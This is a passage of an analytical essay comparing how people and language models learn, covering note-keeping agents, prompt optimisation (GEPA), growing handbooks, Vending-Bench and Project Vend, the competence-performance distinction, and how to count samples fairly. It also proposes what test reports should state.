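A system by Frieder (2026), described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, relied more openly on files. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card with no internet connection. The model tested its ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the hypotheses it had ruled out and any program it might reuse. When its context filled up, it continued from these files. The best version scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, and no version trained its weights on the test games. However, one of Frieder's entered versions used weights from earlier reinforcement learning, and according to the abstract the results came from many design choices together, so the files explain only part of them. Still, the list of ruled-out hypotheses addresses the weakness of an ordinary note, which gives the conclusion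 without the failures behind it.

Another solution is to keep everything and look things up. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the competition's prize for papers, gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. The model then doesn't have to guess in advance what it will need, but it does have to know what to search for, which the models in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with long documents often didn't.

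Strategies that people write from their own experience of the games can also fail to transfer. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke, raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. The written strategies carried the experience well only to games that resembled those it came from, and *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games is weak evidence of success on new ones.

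Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, offer an explanation for such failures by distinguishing memory of what happened from memory of how to do something. A log of a finished task records what happened, and it helps with a new task only if somebody has worked out which steps depended on which. Their example is the game Minecraft, where a player needs a furnace to get iron, iron to make a pickaxe, the pickaxe to mine diamonds, and diamonds to make a diamond axe. A model that knows what all these things are may still try to "smelt diamond". Leung and colleagues want models to keep an explicit map of such dependencies. But they admit that a model drawing the map from written documents can make errors about the order of steps and copy them into the map meant to prevent them. Any model that writes its own notes can copy its errors into them in the same way.

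### Rewriting a prompt after failed attempts

The GEPA method is almost exactly Patel's relay of saxophone students, with copies of a model in place of the students. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced it in *GEPA* (2025) and directly compared learning from written notes with reinforcement learning, in which practice changes the model's weights.

GEPA starts with a short prompt. In each round, it runs the model on a few examples and collects full records of the attempts, with written feedback from the program that scores them. A language model then diagnoses the failures and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one example, rather than always using the one with the best average. This keeps lessons about rare cases even when the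 prompts that contain them are mediocre elsewhere.

The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers depend on more than one Wikipedia article. In HoVer, the model has to find the articles relevant to a claim. IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions about the form of an answer. In PUPA, the model has to get help from an outside system without revealing private details.

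| Task | Original prompt (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | GEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |

Reinforcement learning had 24,000 attempts at each task. GEPA reached its best prompt after between 678 and about 6,900 attempts, most of which it used only to check candidate prompts. One of its prompts for finding articles included the advice that the first search usually covers only part of the question, so the next should look for the linked person or place that is still missing. An experienced researcher might give a new colleague the same kind of advice, and a fresh copy of the model could use it at once.

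This is the clearest evidence against the view that notes from failed attempts cannot replace practice. But the two methods did not receive the same information. GEPA read written feedback, which for the search tasks named the articles that the model had failed to find, while reinforcement learning got only a number. More detailed feedback should reduce the number of attempts needed, whether or not the model learns through written notes. Reinforcement learning also seems to have worked poorly, since it gained just one point on HotpotQA, and it trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Better training might have closed some of the gap.

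GEPA's advantage also varied with the task. On IFBench, it gained less than two points, and a variant that combined parts of different prompts lowered the score to 28.2 per cent, well below the original score. A later version of the paper added mathematics problems, and GEPA's average lead over reinforcement learning fell from 10 points to 6. Advice on where to search is easy to state and follow, but with harder mathematics, a model that has read good advice may still be unable to carry it out.

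### Handbooks that grow with experience

GEPA produces a fairly short prompt, which has to leave out most details. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the notes grow into something like a staff handbook. One copy of a model attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short separate entries, such as a warning about a particular command. The system counts how often each entry has helped or done harm. It adds and amends entries one at a time and removes duplicates, but never rewrites the whole handbook.

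The reason is a failure that the researchers call *context collapse*. They studied an earlier method in which a model rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens and the model was getting 66.7 per cent of tasks right. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no notes.

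On AppWorld, where a model carries out everyday errands in simulated apps for email, payments and music, the handbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent. The model wrote the handbook by going through a set of practice tasks up to five times, and the researchers then tested the model on different tasks. GEPA raised the same model's score only to 46.4 per cent, so its large gains on search questions did not extend to these errands. This may be partly because AppWorld requires many small facts about how each app behaves, too many to fit in a short prompt.

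The handbook worked almost as well on AppWorld when the model wasn't given the correct answers, because it could check whether its code ran. Labelling figures in financial reports gave no such signal. On that task, a model's score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it built up its handbook as it worked, without correct answers. With no way to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, it wrote down false lessons and then followed them.

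In *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues (2023), a language model wrote a short reflection after each failed attempt at a task and then tried again. It eventually solved 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game, where mistakes were easy to identify. On a simulated shopping site, the researchers stopped after four attempts because scores were not rising and the reflections were not helping. The household result doesn't show that notes would help with new tasks, because the model was retrying the same ones and a note could simply record where a lamp was.

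Greenblatt expected that a learner's ability to judge its own work would limit reinforcement learning, and these results show that it limits notes too. If a shop's model refunds the wrong person and no one tells it, it may record the refund as a success. An employee whose manager never checks her work could also learn the wrong rule, but she may notice a colleague's surprise, or an angry email two weeks later, and connect it with what she did.

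### Weeks of real work

Most of these tests last minutes or hours. People could play an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes, and a task in AppWorld is a single errand. Patel's editors improve over months, and there is much less evidence over periods that long.

*Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025), had models run a simulated vending machine over many days, ordering stock, setting prices, paying a daily fee and keeping notes outside their context. The best models of early 2025 usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and then it rarely recovered. The researchers expected these failures to occur once the context filled up and early events dropped out of view, but they found no clear connection. The models seem to have failed because they misinterpreted a situation and kept acting on the mistake, which a larger memory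 would not have prevented.

Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model had tools for keeping notes because the full history would not fit into its context. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that the model gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, so a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense. The model agreed and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again, even though it had the means to write down what it had concluded.

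That outcome resembles the knowing-doing gap more than a loss of information. It also resembles cases where habits from training override a written policy. A new employee might also give in to persistent colleagues, but she would probably not need to hear the same point again a week later.

In the project's next phase, later in 2025, the shop had newer, stronger models, customer records and better tools for tracking stock. Anthropic also made the model follow set procedures, such as checking a supplier's price and delivery time before quoting a price to a customer. The shop mostly stopped losing money, and Anthropic thought the procedures were among the most useful changes. People had written them after watching the earlier failures, so experience did pass to the model in writing, but the model did not find the lessons itself. The stronger models may have helped as much as the procedures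 did.

Models have improved greatly since then, and Dean Ball's account of Opus 4.6 looking through his old projects suggests that at least some now make good use of their records. One user's account cannot show how much the records helped, because a stronger model would also do better without them. A shop could test this by giving three copies of one model the same week of new refund requests. The first copy would have no record of earlier work, the second would have the notes it had written over six months, and the third could search every past chat and its outcome. If the copy with notes did no better than the copy with nothing, the notes had not carried the experience. If the copy with the full record did much better than both, the past chats contained useful experience that the model had left out of its notes. If all three did equally badly on cases that an employee of six months handles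 well, that would be evidence for Patel's saxophone comparison, which currently has none.

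## How to compare people and models fairly on generalisation and sample efficiency

When the shop tests three copies of one model, it can keep everything equal except their records. It can't do this with a model and an employee, because they have different pasts and experimenters usually prepare them differently. In at least one case, unequal preparation may explain the whole difference in results.

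### A grammar test with unequal preparation

Lakretz and colleagues tested people in 2021 and language models in 2022 on sentences such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous." The verb has to be "interrupts" because the boy does the interrupting, but the plural nouns on either side of "boy" make "interrupt" tempting. The people did better, and on the hardest type of sentence the models did worse than guessing.

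Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had received instructions and 40 training trials, with feedback after every trial, while the models had seen only the beginning of each sentence. Lampinen therefore put two or eight correct sentences before each question, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." These examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test, and none was of the hardest type.

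Without this help, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, got 91.8 per cent of the hardest type wrong. Its error rate fell to 19.2 per cent with two sentences and 15.8 per cent with eight. Two sentences were enough for it to make fewer errors than people on every type. A model a tenth of its size also did better than people.

Lampinen then reanalysed the human data. When people first saw the hardest sentences after their training, they were not clearly better than guessing. They may have improved during the experiment, but only 55 people finished it and each saw that type of sentence five times, so there is too little data to tell.

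The tasks still differed in other ways, since the people looked for mistakes in Italian while the models chose between two verbs in English. The results therefore cannot be used to rank people and models on grammar, but they do remove the earlier evidence that models lacked the ability. The help consisted of examples. Written instructions helped Chinchilla less, which is unsurprising because nobody had trained it to follow them.

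### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. People who know English grammar well still lose track of long sentences because their working memory is limited. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

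He draws on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They therefore probably know about falling and merely lack control of their hands. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees may be unable to make English sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence.

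Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, image-recognition networks that had to pick from a fixed list of labels made the seemingly bizarre choice of "crossword puzzle" for certain patterns of noise. When people had to pick from the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Networks of that kind also could not reliably learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, and neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain that failure.

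Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They describe several things that can hide competence in a language model. A question may demand an additional skill. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English often does worse than the probabilities it assigns to them would suggest, because it also has to make an explicit judgement. The model may also have too little room to reason before it answers, or another process inside it may interfere. They complain that researchers readily doubt that a model's success reflects competence, but usually accept its failure as evidence that it lacks competence.

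The distinction is easy to abuse, because anyone who believes an ability exists can blame each failure on some obstacle. It becomes testable if researchers name the obstacle in advance and predict that removing it will improve the results. Claims about human competence need the same evidence. For example, someone who assumed that people handle nested clauses perfectly would have dismissed Chinchilla for errors that people make more often than it does.

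The main objection to Lampinen's method is that the prompt may supply the ability the test is meant to measure, since eight nested sentences could teach a model how nesting works. Lampinen checked this by replacing the nested examples, one at a time, with sentences such as "The scientist researches what the teachers see", which complete one subject and verb before starting the next. Even with no nested examples, Chinchilla did much better than people on the hardest type. Nested examples improved its results slightly further, so they did teach the model a little.

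The prompt probably worked mainly by indicating what kind of text to continue. Chinchilla's training data included many hurried forum posts, and Lampinen found clear grammatical errors in at least 7 of the 43 nested sentences he examined from that data. He compares testing a model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. The objection to the prompt also applies to the people's 40 training trials, which included the hardest type. A fair test would give people and models the same examples and vary how closely these resemble the test questions.

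### Four combinations of instructions and practice

Equal treatment means testing people and models under the same four conditions: no instructions or practice, instructions only, practice only, and both. Suppose the shop does this with 100 new refund requests. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Preparation | People, correct answers | Model, correct answers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 30 | Model by 10 |
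| Instructions only | 55 | 75 | Model by 20 |
| Practice only | 60 | 40 | People by 20 |
| Both | 85 | 80 | People by 5 |

A typical comparison sets experienced employees, who have read the policy and practised, against a model that has only read it. The employees win by 85 to 75, but a lead of 10 for people appears nowhere in the table. It mixes two effects:

85 − 75 = (85 − 55) + (55 − 75) = 30 − 20

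Practice raises people's scores by 30 points, and the model scores 20 points higher than people when both work from instructions alone. The unmatched comparison hides the model's advantage and overstates the lead people have when both learners get everything. The opposite mismatch is just as misleading. If a model that had practised on simulated refunds were compared with employees on their first day, it would score 80 to their 55, a larger lead than it has in any row.

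The table also separates claims that people in this debate often confuse. The second row shows first-attempt performance from a written policy. The difference between the second row and the last, within each learner, shows how much practice adds to instructions. In this example it adds 30 points for people and 5 for the model. A small gain like the model's could mean that it learns little from practice, or that it started too near the top to gain much.

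Practice and instructions can each change a model's context or its weights, so the full design for a model has more than four cells. Fresh copies of one model can take every version of the test, but people who have read a policy can't then be tested as if they hadn't, so each combination needs its own group of people. In the first row, both learners still need to know that their job is to answer customers, or the model may fail as Chinchilla did. Experimenters also can't stop people in the practice-only group from instructing themselves, as learners seem to have done in the "tick" experiments.

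### How instructions change a learning curve

People's learning curves also depend on what they have read. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. They told 71 players only which keys to use. Another 72 first read the game's original manual and answered questions about it, and a third group of 72 watched a fairly good player for a minute and a half.

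In their first game, players without help scored 356 points on average, those who had watched someone play scored 1,144, and those who had read the manual scored 1,848. The last figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1,144 to 2,552). Even so, a few minutes with the manual or the video raised beginners' scores about as much as five minutes of play. Tsividis and colleagues give only first-game scores for these groups, so the manual's advantage may have lasted, or the other players may soon have caught up.

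Researchers often present human learning curves like these alongside those of networks that learn by trial and error. Within 15 minutes, people beat the Frostbite score of a network that had played for 920 hours. But the network had to learn to see as well as to play, and it had no manual. Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) argue in *Avoiding frostbite* that a machine that learns as people do must also be able to learn from others, partly because language conveys things a learner cannot observe.

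Manuals can help machines learn with much less practice. The Decoder describes a 2023 system by Wu and colleagues that used the manual for another Atari game, Skiing. It needed as few as 13 million frames of play, compared with 80 billion for an earlier program without a manual. The two programs may have differed in other ways, so the manual may not account for the whole 6,000-fold reduction. Still, the 80 billion figure measures a machine's sample efficiency only when it learns without instructions.

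Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, came closer to the four-cell design. They had 120 people play simple video games with unknown rules, and let each player lose up to 15 lives per game. A third of the players had no advice, a third read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice from a computer program that had played before. The program itself also played with and without the same messages. It treats advice and experience as two sources of evidence about the rules:

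P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) · P(advice | rules) · P(rules)

Suppose the program starts by assigning equal probability to yellow squares being deadly and being harmless. It estimates that a player who knew they were deadly would write "avoid yellow" with probability 0.6, and that one who knew they were harmless would write it with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) After reading the message, it calculates the probability that yellow is deadly as 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent, without having lost a life. Touching a yellow square would change the same probability.

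Advice helped both the people and the program avoid dangerous objects and make important discoveries sooner. The formula makes precise the idea that instructions and practice lie on one scale. However, it covers only what a learner believes about the rules, which in these games can be written as a short program. It does not cover the skill of carrying out a plan, which the saxophone student lacks. The program also used a language model to interpret and write advice but planned its moves by separate methods, so it was not an ordinary language model.

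Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied what practice adds for players who already know the rules. One of their games was Othello on a small board. Beginners tend to choose the move that flips the most discs, which often leaves them with poor moves later. Guo and colleagues used a search program to find the positions where this greedy move was a trap, and measured:

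trap avoidance = trap positions where the player chose a better move / all trap positions

Over repeated games, people shifted fairly steadily from greedy moves to better strategy. Language-model systems designed to learn from their own earlier games made uneven gains that often did not last. This evidence supports Patel's complaint better than a comparison of final scores would, because it shows how each player changed from game to game.

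### New cases for people and for models

A refund dispute can be new to an employee but familiar to a model that has read millions of them. Lampinen searched Chinchilla's training text for the test sentences and found none, but nobody can search everything a person has heard. CL-bench uses invented laws and products partly for this reason.

A good score on new cases also does not establish what the learner has learned. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes making two separate changes to each task, one only to details that should not matter and the other to the rule or fact that decides the answer. In the shop example, replacing the dented kettle with a dented toaster should not affect the answer, but moving the order to the customer's own account should. A learner that refuses all these requests has learned to refuse rather than to check the account, which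 testing only on different products would not reveal.

The same idea applies to learning during a task. Two systems may both fail at first and then succeed, one by changing the part of its plan that the evidence contradicted and the other by making fresh attempts until one works. To tell them apart, researchers can change the evidence and see whether the corresponding part of the plan changes. They also have to give both systems the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation. Kim and Kim think that counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, measures efficiency but does not show what the player learned.

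### What counts as a sample

Sample efficiency is harder to compare than accuracy because the number of samples depends on when you start counting and what counts as one sample.

Counting only the new task can favour the model, but the result depends on how the model learns. In Han and McClelland's chess ranking, models needed fewer rounds than people when the statements were in context, but more than people when fine-tuned.

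People look far more efficient than models if we also count the language each took in before the task. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion has had 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much.

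But a child also learns from seeing, hearing and touching things. The same essay puts all of this at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so the person still learns from far less data than the model. Counting in bits reverses this result. Physiologists estimate from recordings of guinea-pig cells that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which gives 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text of 40 trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a third as much.

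| What counts | Person | Model | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new task only | About 10 rounds | At most 2 rounds, in context | Model |
| All language so far, in tokens | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | Person, by 50,000 to 500,000 times |
| All the senses, in tokens | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | Person, by 100 to 10,000 times |
| Sight against text, in bits | 2 × 10¹⁵ by age 12 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | Model, by about 3 times |

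The last two rows give different results mainly because a token of video represents much more raw data than a token of text. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens in a model's context, and in an hour the eyes send about 36 billion bits to the brain. Each video token therefore corresponds to roughly 36,000 bits, compared with 16 for a token of text. Neither tokens nor bits are clearly the right unit. Most of what the eyes send is repetitive, so counting bits overstates how much a child could learn from it. The last row also leaves out the images and video that many models train on.

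There is no agreed unit for measuring how much training evolution has given people. If every ancestor's life counts as a sample, a person has had more training than any model. But ancestors could pass on only what fits in the genome. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the genome at about 3 gigabytes, only 1 or 2 per cent of which codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The essay suggests that evolution supplied something like the settings and goals of learning, and that the brain acquires most of its knowledge during life.

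### Whether the efficiency gap disappears

Some people conclude that the gap between people and models is largely an illusion. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent some 16 years learning about objects, speed and other people, whereas many of the networks in such comparisons start from random weights. Take away people's background knowledge and they slow down too. In one simple platform game, players took about two minutes to finish with the normal graphics and more than 20 when experimenters disguised the objects and surfaces. (Blurring alone seems to matter less. When Tsividis and colleagues made Frostbite's birds and fish unrecognisable, first-game scores did not clearly change.)

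On this view, the remaining gap comes largely from economic choices. New text has been cheap, so developers have had little reason to learn more from each page, although training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text. The brain is also much bigger than a leading model, with at least 100 trillion connections against perhaps 5 trillion weights, and bigger networks learn more from each example. Learning in a simulated world can also replace real attempts with computation.

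The point about size has a limit, which follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in the research that produced Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. When a developer splits a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the term for size is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its former value without raising the loss, which reduces the tokens needed by a factor of:

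1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

*The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds this to ten and concludes that size cannot explain a gap of thousands or millions. But the formula describes only current networks, which learn to predict text and mostly see each page once. A different training method could have a different curve.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a car company's billions of miles. But he replies that no known method can learn to drive as the teenager does, even with comparable prior experience. If one existed, a company could let a program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then give it 30 hours in a real car. He thinks this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did, so somebody would have done it.

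Defenders of the argument answer that the resulting network might be too large for a car's computer. One of them gave about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. Byrnes does not believe size or cost is the obstacle. Nobody has run a full-scale test, so his reply rests partly on the assumption that companies would have found such a method if it worked.

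He also doubts that the senses account for the difference. Most of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same point and adds that deaf people who use sign language and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is strong evidence against using the bits in the last row of the table to explain human learning.

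Models still need many attempts at each problem after pretraining, and people's earlier experience does not explain why. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has an already capable model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. This comparison starts after the student's general education and the model's pretraining, so it avoids most of the dispute about childhood. The gap is large when models learn by updating their weights, but it does not appear when they learn in context on simple tasks like the chess ranking.

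Whether to count earlier experience depends on the purpose of the test. A shop choosing between a model and a new employee should count only experience with the new task, because it doesn't pay for the model's pretraining or the employee's childhood. A researcher who wants to know whether brains have a better learning method than models has to match the earlier experience of the two as far as possible, or at least report it.

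### What a report should state

Reports on tests seldom give enough detail for either purpose. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. Only 49 included results for people, and only one of those mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the test they took differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models against this standard and recommended that developers describe in more detail how they get models to perform at their best.

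For a comparison of learning, the report should state at least the following.

| Item | For people | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure | Experience with similar tasks, and how the researchers recruited and excluded people | Training on similar tasks, and any search of the training data for test items |
| Instructions | The exact text, the time allowed for reading, and whether people could consult it later | The exact text in the context, including any examples |
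| Attempts | The number of attempts and the time for each | The number of attempts, the amount of reasoning, and whether the score is for the best attempt or the average |
| Feedback | Whether people learned only that they were wrong, or also why | The same, including any automatic checks |
| Memory between attempts | Notes, and the time between sessions | What the harness kept: nothing, chosen notes, or the full record |
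| Changes to the weights | A later test without the instructions | Whether training changed the weights, and on how many examples |

For people, the last row needs an indirect test. Researchers can take the instructions away, wait a week and test the participants again. A model whose weights have not changed should get the same test in a new session with an empty context. If the model has notes, researchers should run the test both with and without them.
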